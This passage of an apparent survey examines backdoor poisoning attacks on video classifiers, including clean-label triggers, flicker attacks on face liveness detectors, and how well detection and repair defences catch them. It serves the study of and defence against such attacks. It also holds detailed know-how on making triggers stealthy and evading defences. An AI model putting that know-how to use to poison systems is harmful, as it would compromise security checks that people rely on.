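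Some gestures can be recognized from a single frame, so a gesture trigger is not necessarily temporal. Crossed hands are visible in every frame until the person lets go, and a sideways bend is visible in a single posture. A model that scored postures one at a time and averaged the results could learn either. Nodding comes closer to requiring the sequence, because one frame shows only a lowered head, which could also belong to someone reading or looking at the floor.

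People nod, lean and cross their hands in everyday life, so they can accidentally activate a backdoor that uses one of these movements as its trigger. The attacker needs a movement that is rare enough to avoid such accidents but ordinary enough not to draw attention. These requirements conflict, because a reviewer could notice an unusual movement that keeps appearing in the recordings of one class.

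### What a motion-only network does with a corner patch

Two-stream video models use one network for the colour frames (the RGB stream) and another that receives only optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture moved between two frames. These models average the two networks' class scores.

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues tested their clean-label attack on a two-stream model, which uses RGB frames and optical flow. Their trigger is a square of 20 by 20 pixels in the bottom right corner, with a pattern that differs from frame to frame. They calculated the pattern in advance to push an unpoisoned RGB network towards the target class. They altered 70 percent of the target class's videos in UCF-101, computed the flow from the altered videos with the standard TV-L1 algorithm, and used I3D for both streams.

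| Input | ASR |
|---|---|
| RGB stream | 68.5% |
| Flow stream | 15.2% |
| Both streams, scores averaged | 54.7% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the two kinds of input. They had optimised the pattern for colour frames, and the flow calculation turns it into something else. The algorithm adds to the problem because it assumes that a point keeps roughly the same brightness as it moves. A patch whose pattern changes in place violates that assumption, so the algorithm searches for movement where there is none. Its estimate inside the square probably depends partly on chance resemblances between successive patterns, which were not designed to indicate the target class.

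The experiment shows that a trigger can change from frame to frame and still lose most of its effect when the model receives only motion. The remaining 15.2 percent is hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues do not give the figure for an unpoisoned flow network. If that figure were near 1 percent, as chance would suggest for 101 classes, the flow network would have learned a weak backdoor from the distorted patch.

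Adding the flow stream was only a partial defence, since the combined model's ASR was still about four fifths of the RGB stream's. When predictions are averaged, a confident one can outweigh an uncertain one. Hammoud and colleagues found that adding sound also gave only partial protection. On Kinetics-Sounds, they summed the predictions of a poisoned video network and a clean audio network, and the ASR fell from 98.19 to 63.41 percent for frame lag and from 99.22 to 69.24 percent for motion blur. When they instead trained one classifier on the features of both networks, the ASR was back at 98.19 percent for frame lag and 98.58 percent for motion blur.

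The flow result does not carry over to triggers made of timing or movement. The estimated flow between two copies of a frame is zero everywhere, which could make frame lag easier to learn from flow than from colour. A spot moving along a fixed path would leave a consistent streak in the flow. Zhao and colleagues tested neither trigger. A victim who added a flow stream as protection could be more vulnerable to an attacker who knew about it.

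### Are these data sets a fair test?

A model can classify UCF-101 videos with little use of frame order, as the high accuracy of frame-averaging networks showed. Of the four event-camera data sets, only DVS-Gesture records actions. The other three, N-MNIST, N-Caltech101 and CIFAR10-DVS, are recordings of still pictures made while the camera or the picture moved, so the correct label does not depend on frame order at all.

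Classifying UCF-101 clips hardly requires timing, but this does not undermine a high attack success rate (ASR) under wrong labels. Only the trigger predicts the labels of the poisoned clips, which gives the network a reason to attend to time. UCF-101 is, if anything, a harder data set for the attacker, so if a network learns frame lag there, the same attack could well work on a task that needs timing.

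The event-camera data sets may also favour the attacker because the camera made the same quick movements in every N-MNIST and N-Caltech101 recording. All clean recordings therefore share a rhythm, and any disturbance of it stands out. Real actions have no common rhythm, since people wave quickly or slowly and a clip may begin at any point of the movement. A recording at 1.2 times normal speed would fall well within that variation, so an ASR of 96 percent for this trigger on pictures of objects is weak evidence of how well it would work on people.

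A more serious problem is that clean accuracy, on data that single frames can solve, measures mainly whether the network still recognises scenes and objects. A network that had learned to assign every clip with an odd rhythm to one class might have lost much of its ability to judge frame order, yet its accuracy on UCF-101 would barely fall. The near-zero drop in clean accuracy with frame lag and motion blur triggers therefore doesn't show that a model can still tell opening a door from closing one.

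Failures are just as hard to interpret. Shift failed under clean labels on data where the picture alone explains the label, so the network had no need to use anything else. Failure could be expected there, and it does not show that order-only triggers fail in general.

Something-Something V2 would be a better test because accuracy on it depends heavily on frame order. However, reordering its clips can change their correct labels, a problem that does not show up on UCF-101. A reversed clip of someone opening a drawer looks convincingly like someone closing it, so a model that answers "closing" is correct whether or not it has a backdoor. An experimenter would have to choose a reordering that does not turn one class into another, and measure how an unpoisoned model classifies the reordered clips. Neither Hammoud and colleagues nor the two event-camera studies used a data set of this kind.

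## Poisoning video data without changing the labels

Riaño and colleagues' Shift trigger may have failed because it barely changed the recordings, or because the poisoned recordings kept their correct labels. Correct labels get poisoned videos past a reviewer, but they make it much harder to teach a model the trigger.

### Why correct labels protect the model

Suppose the attacker in the company example adds the white square to 50 videos that really show waving. The network can label them correctly from the movement alone, so it gains almost nothing from learning the square. In mislabelled videos, by contrast, only the square predicts the label.

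The training rule shows how large the difference is. If the network gives a video's label the probability $p$, training tries to reduce the loss $-\log p$. Each video pushes up the network's raw score $z$ for its label with a strength of

$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

and every feature of the video that contributes to the score, including a trigger, shares in that push. As a hypothetical example, a network that already recognises waving might give a waving video $p = 0.99$, so the push is 0.01. A running video with the wrong label "waving" might have $p = 0.01$ and a push of 0.99. The 50 clean-label videos together then push about half as hard as a single mislabelled one.

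These numbers change during training. At the start, the network is unsure about every video, so it can learn the trigger along with the action. A clean-label trigger is therefore most likely to work if the network can learn it early and easily.

A second difficulty is that, at test time, the square has to outweigh the evidence that a video shows running. Poisoned-label training teaches the network to give the square that much weight. In clean-label training, the square appears only in videos of waving, so the network may learn to treat it as weak evidence for "waving" that doesn't outweigh the sight of someone running.

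*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the same pattern in image research, where clean-label attacks need higher poisoning rates and still reach lower success rates. To compensate, an attacker can choose a trigger that the network already associates with the target class, so that little is left to learn. The attacker can also make $1 - p$ larger by picking videos that are hard for the network to classify or by damaging the content that makes a video easy to classify.

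### A patch computed in advance

Zhao and colleagues first tested whether a clean-label image attack that Turner and colleagues developed in 2019 works on video. The attack slightly distorts pictures of the target class, so that a network has more trouble recognising them, and then adds a fixed patch. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 30 percent of the target class with a patch covering 1 percent of the picture.

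| Data set | Condition | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures, 10 classes | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Many classes with few examples each | 43.7% |
| VOC2012, 10 classes | Large pictures | 25.2% |
| UCF-101, 10 classes | Video with small frames | 47.2% |
| UCF-101, all classes | Video, large frames, many classes | 1.1% |

They conclude that image attacks are likely to fail under four conditions: video input, high resolution, many classes with few examples, and correct labels. Each of the first three lowered attack success by 31 to 53 points by itself. Every row uses correct labels, so the experiment does not measure their effect.

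The rows also differ in more than the named condition. Thirty percent of a class is 1,500 pictures in CIFAR-10, 150 in CIFAR-100 and 30 videos in UCF-101, so some of the decline may be due to fewer poisoned examples. The image experiments used a different network from the video experiments.

To make the attack work on UCF-101, Zhao and colleagues first trained a clean copy of the victim's network. They then adjusted the pixels of a patch $q$ until the clean network assigned videos from the other classes to the target class $t$. In symbols, they minimised

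$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} -\log p_t(x_i \text{ with } q)$$

over the $M$ training videos that do not belong to the target class. The result is one pattern for all videos, though it differs from frame to frame. Because it already resembles the target class to a trained network, it has an advantage over a white square, which means nothing to the network at first.

They also weakened the content of the poisoned videos by changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 levels before adding the patch, so that the clean network no longer recognised the action. One version drives the network towards equal probabilities for all classes, and the other drives it away from the correct class, often to a confident wrong answer. A person still sees the labelled action, but the network's $p$ is lower, so training pushes it harder towards the patch. At test time the attacker adds only the patch.

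With a patch of 20 by 20 pixels and 30 percent of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) against I3D on UCF-101 was 82.2 percent. It was 61.2 percent with a patch 16 pixels wide and 93.7 percent with one 28 pixels wide. Across ten target classes, the ASR ranged from 70.2 to 91.3 percent, while that of the adapted image attack never exceeded 3.8 percent.

An ablation varies one part of the attack at a time to show how much each contributes. Each cell gives the ASR in percent on UCF-101, then on HMDB-51.

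| Patch | No perturbation | Away from the correct class | Towards equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.0; 0.0 | 0.0; 1.4 | 0.0; 0.0 |
| Random, new in each frame | 2.2; 0.0 | 0.0; 4.1 | 1.7; 0.0 |
| Optimised on a clean network | 61.1; 69.2 | 82.2; 81.0 | 76.9; 81.7 |

Perturbation raises the optimised patch's success rate by 12 to 21 points but doesn't make the other two effective. Most of the success therefore comes from the optimisation, and it is unclear how much of it depends on a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues designed the patch to fool a clean network, and the victim trains a similar network on nearly the same data. The ablation doesn't test the patch on an unpoisoned version of the victim's network, so it doesn't show how often the patch would have worked without poisoning.

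The attack success rate (ASR) depends strongly on the poisoning rate, which is indirect evidence that poisoning matters. The ASR stays above 60 percent when the attacker alters 20 to 70 percent of the target class and drops steeply outside that range. If the patch fooled any network by itself, the poisoning rate would hardly affect the ASR.

Surprisingly, the ASR is almost zero when the attacker poisons every video in the target class, even though all of them then contain the patch. Zhao and colleagues suspect that without clean examples the network learns almost nothing about the class's original features and relies on new ones that are more salient than the patch, but they do not identify these features. The perturbation may be one of them, since it covers the whole frame and appears in every video of the class and no others, and the attacker leaves it out at test time. Repeating the experiment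 without the perturbation would test this explanation.

Zhao and colleagues also report an ASR of 68.1 percent after poisoning "0.001%" of the entire data set, which is hard to reconcile with the range of 20 to 70 percent. That percentage would be about a tenth of one video, so they presumably mean the fraction 0.001, or roughly ten videos. But ten videos are 10 percent of the target class, and at that rate the ASR should already have dropped steeply.

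Although the labels are correct, the patch is an opaque square of odd colours in the corner of every frame, so anyone who pauses a poisoned video can see it. "Clean-label" describes an attack's labels and "temporal" describes where its trigger lies, so an attack can have one property without the other. Frame lag is temporal, but Hammoud and colleagues gave their lagging videos wrong labels. The blue flicker is both clean-label and temporal, which makes it the more relevant attack for a victim who checks labels and single frames.

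### Poisoning the hardest videos

Guo, Tondi and Barni wanted their blue flicker to stay faint, so they could not make it resemble the target class and instead chose which videos to poison.

The attacker trains a detector on the victim's training set and poisons the live videos that the detector is least confident are live. In these videos the network has the least evidence from the face and its movements, so $1 - p$ is largest and the flicker can contribute the most. Guo, Tondi and Barni call this outlier poisoning. The attacker can also suppress the true features of the chosen videos with a perturbation similar to that of Zhao and colleagues but much weaker (a limit of 0.01, which Guo, Tondi and Barni describe as invisible).

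They compared these methods with random selection. The main detector was a recurrent model trained on 410 live and 1,200 replayed videos from the Replay-Attack collection. They also tested I3D on the same data, and the recurrent model on MSU-MFSD, a smaller collection with 165 live training videos. The training flicker always had a strength of 0.07. In the table, the poisoning rate is a share of the live class, and each cell gives the ASR in percent at a test strength of 0.07 and then of 0.3.

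| Detector and data | Poisoning rate | Random videos | Hardest videos | Hardest, features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, Replay-Attack | 10% | 2; 5 | 2; 5 | 3; 6 |
| Recurrent, Replay-Attack | 20% | 2; 5 | 17; 48 | 6; 25 |
| Recurrent, Replay-Attack | 30% | 2; 5 | 52; 79 | 63; 99 |
| Recurrent, Replay-Attack | 40% | 2; 7 | 75; 98 | 80; 99 |
| Recurrent, Replay-Attack | 50% | 7; 27 | 93; 100 | 90; 99 |
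| I3D, Replay-Attack | 30% | 14; 92 | 92; 100 | 94; 100 |
| I3D, Replay-Attack | 40% | 21; 91 | 96; 99 | 99; 100 |
| Recurrent, MSU-MFSD | 30% | 17; 60 | 40; 87 | 30; 79 |
| Recurrent, MSU-MFSD | 40% | 27; 81 | 53; 87 | 63; 98 |

On the main detector, the attack's success depends on which videos are poisoned. With 30 percent of the live class poisoned, all three columns use the same trigger, trigger strength and number of videos, but the ASR at the higher test strength is 5 percent for random videos and 79 percent for the hardest. No method works at 10 percent (41 videos).

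Suppressing features gives mixed results. It raises the ASR from 79 to 99 percent at a poisoning rate of 30 percent but lowers it from 48 to 25 percent at a poisoning rate of 20 percent. On MSU-MFSD it also helps at one rate and hurts at the other. Guo, Tondi and Barni suggest that a network trained on the altered videos may learn different features of live faces from those the attacker suppressed. Some of these differences could also be chance, since the tables don't show the variation between training runs.

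With the strong test flicker, even random poisoning of I3D reaches a 92 percent attack success rate, and Guo, Tondi and Barni infer that 3D networks may be easier to poison than recurrent ones. But distortion from the flicker may explain this result, and they do not report how often an unpoisoned I3D passes replays with that flicker. At a strength of 0.07, where distortion is less likely to be the cause, random poisoning reaches 14 percent and poisoning the hardest videos reaches 92 percent. This is good evidence for the selection method, particularly because the attacker ranked the videos with a small recurrent model very different from I3D.

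The more effective attacks also reduce the detector's accuracy on clean videos more. On Replay-Attack, the recurrent detector's clean accuracy was about 99 percent, and random poisoning did not change it. Poisoning the hardest videos lowered it to 97.6 percent at a poisoning rate of 30 percent and 96.2 percent at 40 percent. I3D's clean accuracy also started at 99 percent and fell to between 93.2 and 94.5 percent. Guo, Tondi and Barni write that the loss always stays below 5 points at these rates, but their figures for I3D at 40 percent show losses of 5.8 points without feature suppression and 5.2 with it.

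The drop in accuracy may have the same cause as the attack's success. The detector learns how varied real people look from unusual live videos, but if it can predict their label from the flicker, it learns less from their content. On MSU-MFSD, however, random poisoning reduced accuracy about as much as the other methods did, which does not support this explanation.

### Why the 2019 flicker needed so many videos

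According to Guo, Tondi and Barni, the brightness flicker that Bhalerao and colleagues used as a trigger worked with correct labels only when more than half of the live videos were poisoned and the flicker was strong enough to be very visible.

Bhalerao and colleagues picked the videos at random, and their unpoisoned detector rarely misclassified real clips. So almost every video they poisoned was easy, with a small $1 - p$. An attacker can compensate for this only by poisoning more videos or by making the flicker strong enough that the network learns it early.

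The random column of the table shows the same problem with the blue flicker. On the main detector, its ASR stays at 7 percent or below until the attacker poisons half of the live class, when it reaches only 27 percent. A random half of the class contains only about half of the hardest videos, while an attacker who ranks the videos by difficulty can poison all of the hardest fifth by poisoning just a fifth of the class. Changing from brightness to blue made the flicker harder to see but apparently did little to solve the clean-label problem.

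### Poisoned videos without the trigger

Xie, Yan and Hong (2022), in *Stealthy 3D Poisoning Attack on Video Recognition Models*, do not put the trigger in the training videos. Their trigger is a small square of Perlin noise, a computer-graphics technique for generating natural-looking textures. Unlike the patch of Zhao and colleagues, the texture changes smoothly from frame to frame. It alters pixels by only about 8 to 12 levels out of 255.

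The attacker picks a source class and a target class, for example "brushing teeth" and "applying eye make-up". The attacker wants the victim's model to label a tooth-brushing video as make-up when it contains the trigger. To do this, the attacker takes real make-up videos and changes each pixel by at most 8 levels, until their features in a pre-trained network resemble those of tooth-brushing videos with the trigger. A person watching the changed videos still sees someone applying make-up.

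Xie and colleagues do not match the videos one to one. They aim for the features $F(v')$ of a triggered source video to be a weighted average of the features of $N$ poisoned videos:

$$F(v') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i F(v_i), \qquad w_i > 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

If the victim uses a linear classifier, the score of each class is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Each class's score for $v'$ is then the same weighted average of its scores for the poisoned videos. A classifier that gives the target class the highest score on every poisoned video must therefore give it the highest score on $v'$ too. In practice, the attacker satisfies the equality only approximately, and the classifier may not fit every poisoned video.

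The argument holds only if the attacker and the victim compute $F$ with the same network. Xie and colleagues assume that the victim takes a network already trained on Kinetics-400, keeps it frozen and trains only a classifier on top. Guo, Tondi and Barni call this unrealistic, because an attacker cannot dictate how the victim trains. People with little data do often reuse fixed features, and Zhao and colleagues did so in their recurrent model. But if the victim continues training the whole network, the features change and the attacker's averages may no longer hold.

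The attack success rate was 86 to 96 percent for two 3D networks, C3D and I3D, on nine pairs of source and target classes from UCF-101. The attacker poisoned 20 percent of the target class, or about 0.2 percent of the training set. The success rate counts only videos from the chosen source class, and making any video pass as the target class would be harder.

An important missing control is the classifier's accuracy on source-class videos without the trigger. The attacker makes target-class videos resemble source-class videos that carry a faint trigger. Because the trigger is faint, source-class videos may have nearly the same features with or without it, so the classifier might mislabel them even when the trigger is absent. Overall accuracy cannot rule this out. I3D's clean accuracy on UCF-101 fell from 87.5 to 86.3 percent, and mislabelling every video in one of the 101 classes would lower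 it by only about 0.9 points. The training set does contain more unaltered, correctly labelled source-class videos than poisoned ones, which should make this failure less likely.

Two other results add to the doubt about whether the attack needs the trigger. Enlarging the trigger from 10 by 10 to 30 by 30 pixels raised the ASR only from 82.3 to 83.0 percent, and moving it around the frame changed almost nothing. Xie and colleagues attribute the small effect of position to the fact that the poisoned videos do not contain the trigger, but position would also matter little if the trigger were hardly needed. Measuring how many source-class videos the poisoned model mislabels without the trigger would show how much the attack depends on it.

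Their comparison with Zhao and colleagues is not like for like either. They report that the earlier attack succeeded 70 to 91 percent of the time on ten source classes, with "applying eye make-up" as the target. Nine of the ten figures are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published for a different test, in which each of ten classes was the target in turn and the triggered videos came from all the other classes.

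There is better evidence that the Perlin trigger is harder to see. Xie and colleagues showed students pairs of videos and asked whether the two differed. The students reported a difference in 63.8 percent of the pairs with Zhao and colleagues' patch, but in 2.5 percent of the pairs with the Perlin trigger. They also reported a difference in 3.3 percent (8 of 246) of the pairs that were exact duplicates, so they were evidently guessing about the Perlin trigger.

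### What each attacker needs

The clean-label attacks differ in what the attacker must see and what they must change. The last row gives Li and colleagues' poisoned-label attack for comparison.

| Attack | Videos altered | What the attacker must know | Special requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, optimised patch | 30% of target class, 0.3% of the set | Whole training set, victim's architecture | None |
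| Blue flicker, random videos | Half of the live class, with limited success | Only the videos altered | None |
| Blue flicker, hardest videos | 30–50% of the live class, 8–13% of the set | All or most of the training set | None |
| Xie and colleagues, Perlin noise | 20% of target class, 0.2% of the set | Whole training set, and the architecture for full success | Victim keeps the features frozen |
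| Riaño and colleagues, event timing | 10–50% of target class, 1–4% of the set | How the victim divides recordings into frames | None |
| Li and colleagues, Fourier trigger | 20% of every class | List of classes | Victim accepts wrong labels |

The optimised patch of Zhao and colleagues works better when the attacker knows the victim model's architecture. Xie and colleagues prepared poisoned videos with one 3D network and used them to attack a different one. On UCF-101, the patch had an ASR of only 8.6 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for Xie and colleagues' own attack.

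Li and colleagues object that an attacker is unlikely to have the clean training set. The table suggests a distinction between reading the training data and altering it. In the attacks of Zhao and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues, the attacker reads the whole training set but alters less than half a percent of it. In the attack of Li and colleagues, the attacker needs to read very little but alters a fifth of all videos and chooses their labels. Li and colleagues' attack therefore rests on the less realistic assumption for a public data set.

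The objection also fails in the scenario of Guo, Tondi and Barni, where the victim hires someone to collect the videos. A dishonest collector already has the recordings and has time to rank them. The collector can also alter a large share of them, as the flicker requires.

An outsider who uploads a few videos, hoping that a company's software will collect them, doesn't know what else the company has and could only train a clean network on similar videos from elsewhere. The main open question about these attacks is whether that would be good enough. Zhao and colleagues and Guo, Tondi and Barni trained their preparatory networks on the victim's own training videos, and Xie and colleagues also assume the attacker knows that data. Guo, Tondi and Barni say that a large enough part of the data would be enough, but they did not test how large that part must be.

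### Clean-label attacks of 2025 and 2026

No new clean-label attack on ordinary video seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest is the event-timing attack of Riaño and colleagues, who describe it as the first clean-label backdoor attack tested on spiking networks. It doesn't need a preparatory network or videos from other classes. Iwamatsu and colleagues' 2025 attack on face login also keeps the labels correct, but it works on still images.

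Recent image research further weakens the objection about training data. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives a fixed trigger from a formula and general statistical assumptions about natural images, so the attacker can design it without seeing any training images and needs only pictures of the target class to poison. The paper acknowledges the usual difficulty that a fixed pattern has to compete with the content of the target class, and presents its pattern as the best choice under its statistical assumptions.

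A similar calculation might be possible for video. A checkerboard alternates between light and dark across the picture, and the blue flicker with a cycle of two frames alternates over time. Ordinary recordings probably contain little of either pattern, which would make both easy for a network to detect. Guo, Tondi and Barni chose their flicker based on human vision. Nobody has worked out which faint change over time a video network would learn most easily when the labels are correct.

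## Whether inspecting frames one by one misses these triggers

If a poisoned video has the correct label, a victim can find the poisoning only through the trigger itself or its effect on the model. Li and colleagues argue that spreading the trigger over time makes this much harder. Their argument has three steps:

1. Existing defences come from image research and examine the frames of a video individually.
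2. A trigger spread over a clip leaves each frame looking ordinary, because only several frames together activate the backdoor.
3. Existing defences therefore miss the trigger.

They support it with tests of nine detection and repair methods on SlowFast networks trained on poisoned versions of UCF-101.

### What the defences examine

Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and TABOR are forms of trigger inversion. The defender takes a finished model and searches, for each class $t$, for the smallest change that makes the model assign clean inputs to that class. Neural Cleanse looks for a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern $q$ to put there:

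$$\min_{m,q}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} -\log p_t\big((1-m)\,x_i + m\,q\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. A class that needs a much smaller change than the others is probably the target of a backdoor. Li and colleagues take the reciprocal $r_c$ of the trigger size for each class and compute an anomaly index:

$$A_c = \frac{|r_c - \text{median}(r)|}{\text{median}_k\,|r_k - \text{median}(r)|}$$

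An index above 2 marks a class as the target. Suppose the median reciprocal is 1, nine classes typically differ from it by 0.1, and a tenth has a reciprocal of 5. The tenth class then has an index of about 40.

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. The defender blends a suspicious clip with many clean clips and measures how much the predictions vary. Blending normally makes them vary, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the target class, so unusually uniform predictions suggest a trigger.

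Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned videos in the training set using the activations of a late layer of the trained network, which form one vector per video. Activation clustering splits the videos of a class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned if the groups are far enough apart. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most and discards the videos furthest along it.

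The remaining methods are meant to repair the model. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean videos, since a backdoor may use them. Distillation trains the poisoned network to imitate a cleaner copy of itself. Unlearning adds the inverted trigger to clean videos and continues training with the correct labels. Decoupling-based defence (DBD) first trains most of the network without labels, so that wrong labels cannot shape its features.

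None of these methods needs to examine frames one at a time. In SlowFast or I3D, every prediction and every late activation depends on the whole clip. The first step of the argument is therefore wrong about the defences Li and colleagues tested, even though they were designed for images.

Image defences adapted to video can still lose information about time. Riaño and colleagues adapted several to event-camera recordings. In one version of Neural Cleanse, they searched for a single-frame pattern and copied it to all 16 time steps, so the search cannot produce a trigger that depends on timing. For activation clustering and spectral signatures, they averaged the activations over time, which removes most of the timing information before the defence begins. Li and colleagues do not say whether their inverted triggers could differ from frame to frame.

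*BadVideo* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that generate video from text, reports that checks for harmful content in generated videos typically work frame by frame, and that OpenAI's Sora checked one frame per second. These checks look for forbidden content in a model's output, not for triggers in its input.

### Whether each frame looks ordinary

The second step of the argument holds for order-only triggers and frame lag, because they leave every frame authentic. It is doubtful for the Fourier trigger, because by the earlier calculation almost a third of that trigger's energy is in the first frame, where the typical change is about 5.5 grey levels.

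That may be hard to spot in a single picture, but a defender has many pictures. The Fourier attack adds nearly the same pattern to every poisoned clip, so the pattern remains when the defender averages the first frames of all the videos in a class, while the scenes blur together. Li and colleagues moved a fifth of every other class into class 0. With the standard UCF-101 split of about 9,500 training videos, that puts roughly 1,900 poisoned clips there. If a pixel's value varies between videos with a standard deviation of 60 levels, the variation left in the average is

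$$\frac{60}{\sqrt{1900}} \approx 1.4 \text{ levels}$$

The 5.5-level pattern would stand out clearly in such an average. The calculation assumes that the defender has the clips exactly as the attacker altered them. This matches the experiment, because Li and colleagues added the trigger after reducing the videos to 32 frames. This defence uses only single frames but combines them across videos.

### Detection results on SlowFast

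The table gives the published detection results. The first three columns are anomaly indices for the true target class, and the last two give the share of triggered or poisoned videos that the defence caught. All but the Fourier trigger are repeated triggers.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR | STRIP | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 25.7% | 0.0% |
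| White square | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Blended picture | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Sine pattern | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 | 98.8% | 34.9% |
| Warping | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| FTrojan | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 24.9% | 0.0% |

The trigger inversion results are the strongest support for the stealth claim. The Fourier trigger's index stays below the threshold of 2 with all three methods, and with two of them class 0 is almost exactly at the median. Li and colleagues write that the methods detected all the other attacks, but TABOR gave FTrojan an index of 1.9, also below the threshold.

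The scores around 2 or 3 mean little, however. Inversion takes so much computation that Li and colleagues ran it on only 10 of the 101 classes. They published the index only for class 0, so the number of clean classes above the threshold is unknown. As they describe it, the index also lacks a scaling constant of 1.4826. The original method includes this constant so that a threshold of 2 flags about 5 percent of clean classes when trigger sizes follow a bell curve. Without it, the same threshold would flag about 18 percent, or one or two of the nine clean classes.

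STRIP's detection rates do not separate the Fourier trigger from repeated ones. Li and colleagues set STRIP to flag 15 percent of clean clips, a rate at which random flagging would also catch 15 percent of triggered clips. STRIP caught about 25 percent for the Fourier trigger, for warping and for FTrojan, and more than 90 percent for the three conspicuous triggers. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how salient the pattern is, which is unrelated to time.

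Activation clustering caught none of the poisoned videos for four of the six triggers, including the white square. This is probably because the attack poisoned so many videos. Class 0 contains about 20 poisoned videos for every clean one, but the method treats the smaller group as poisoned, so even a perfect separation would flag the clean videos and score 0 percent. The experiment is weak evidence of how activation clustering would perform against an attacker who altered a few videos.

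### Repair results on SlowFast

Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) after the repair, then the clean accuracy in brackets, both in percent.

| Trigger | No defence | Distillation | Pruning | Unlearning | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 97.9 (81.0) | 86.1 (75.4) | 86.8 (80.8) | 97.9 (81.0) | 97.3 (41.9) |
| White square | 98.6 (83.5) | 98.3 (82.2) | 61.7 (83.0) | 49.3 (77.4) | 99.7 (31.8) |
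| Blended picture | 99.4 (83.3) | 99.9 (64.5) | 92.9 (83.1) | 84.9 (77.8) | 99.6 (39.4) |
| Sine pattern | 99.9 (83.8) | 99.9 (80.1) | 96.8 (83.4) | 22.9 (80.8) | 99.9 (37.2) |
| Warping | 95.3 (82.0) | 2.1 (80.5) | 89.7 (80.8) | 1.1 (80.8) | 50.1 (46.9) |
| FTrojan | 83.4 (76.6) | 1.2 (83.1) | 8.0 (79.7) | 0.7 (75.8) | 68.7 (22.2) |

Several repeated triggers survive repair better than the Fourier trigger. The blended picture and the sine pattern have a higher ASR after both pruning and distillation, warping does after pruning, and the white square does after distillation. If these methods fail on video because they ignore time, they should work on a white square that sits in the same corner of every frame.

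DBD cut clean accuracy by at least half in most cases, and it did not remove the backdoor. But Li and colleagues tested a simplified version that saves computing time by skipping the original's last step, which retrains the network on the videos whose labels seem most credible. The simplified version trains the final layers on all the labels, including the wrong ones, so its failure is to be expected.

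Unlearning is the only repair that did worst on the Fourier trigger, where both figures are exactly the same as with no defence. Further training on a small set of clean videos would normally change the accuracy at least a little, as it did for the other five triggers. The defender may never have run the repair, perhaps because PT-RED had not flagged the class. Either way, unlearning builds its correction from the trigger that PT-RED finds, so this result is not separate evidence from the failure of inversion.

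### How much of the effect is due to time

The Fourier trigger's results therefore differ from those of the repeated triggers only in trigger inversion and in the repair that relies on it. The Fourier trigger is both faint and spread over the clip, while most of the repeated ones are neither. The best available control is FTrojan, which is also faint (it scores slightly better on both measures of visibility) but repeats the same change in every frame. FTrojan's indices of 3.4, 2.7 and 1.9 are far closer to the Fourier trigger's 0.1, 1.6 and 0.2 than to the white square's 134.1, 13.5 and 7.2. Low visibility probably explains most of the difference between the Fourier trigger and the conspicuous ones, and spreading the trigger over time can explain at most the small remainder.

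Even that remainder is uncertain, because FTrojan's backdoor was weaker, with an ASR of 83.4 percent, and the two triggers use different spatial frequencies. A better experiment would take the pattern that the Fourier trigger puts in the first frame, repeat it in every frame at the same total strength, and run the same inversions. If the repeated pattern also scored below 2, the Fourier trigger's spread over time would not be the reason for its low score.

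The size of the search is another explanation. Hammoud and colleagues did not attempt inversion, because a defender who allows a different pattern in each frame must search $32 \times 224 \times 224 \times 3$ values (about 4.8 million) for every class, instead of $224 \times 224 \times 3$ (about 150,000). Li and colleagues add that a defender who knows about the Fourier transform still does not know which frequencies to search, because the possible range "extends infinitely". However, a clip of 32 frames has a finite number of frequencies, about 1.6 million per colour channel, and because of collateral damage the defender may not need to find the exact frequencies.

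They also left out UNICORN, a 2023 inversion method that searches for a transform and a trigger together, because it needed too much computation to run on video. It is the only method they discuss that was designed for triggers hidden in a transformed space. Since UNICORN was not run, it can't be counted as having missed the trigger, although in practice the attacker benefits either way.

Trigger inversion can miss even a visible trigger that appears in every frame. Zhao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on an I3D model poisoned with their optimised patch, an opaque square, and the anomaly index stayed below 2, the threshold for detection. They suggest that the triggers the method recovers affect the network's features in much the same way as their patch, so no class stands out. This is plausible because they designed the patch to exploit what a clean network already associates with the target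 class. Video networks have similar weaknesses for many classes, and Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor only if it is an easier shortcut than those weaknesses.

### When a defence on whole clips succeeds

Spectral signatures did much better against the same patch. In a target class with 71 clean videos and 30 poisoned ones, the method removed 29 of the poisoned videos when Zhao and colleagues used only the patch, 28 when they used both the patch and the perturbation that weakens the original content, and 12 when they used only the perturbation.

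The method normally discards 1.5 times as many videos as the defender expects to be poisoned. If it discarded 45 of the 101 videos here, 17 of those discarded in the first test were clean. Discarding 45 videos at random would have removed about 13 poisoned ones, so the 12 it removed in the last test are no better than chance. The activations evidently revealed the patch but not the perturbation.

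Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe their attack as resistant, because its ASR was still above 40 percent with less than 1 percent of the data poisoned. That percentage refers to the whole set, and 1 percent of UCF-101 is about as many videos as the entire target class, so the result does not show that the attack would work with only the two remaining videos. The ASR fell steeply when less than 20 percent of the class was poisoned, which suggests that two would be too few, but they do not report retraining the network after the removal.

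They also tried random sampling, cropping and rotation during training, which lowered the ASR from 82.2 to 56.3 percent.

### Frame lag and motion blur

Hammoud and colleagues tested activation clustering on poisoned UCF-101 data and compared the activations of suspicious videos with those of clean test videos.

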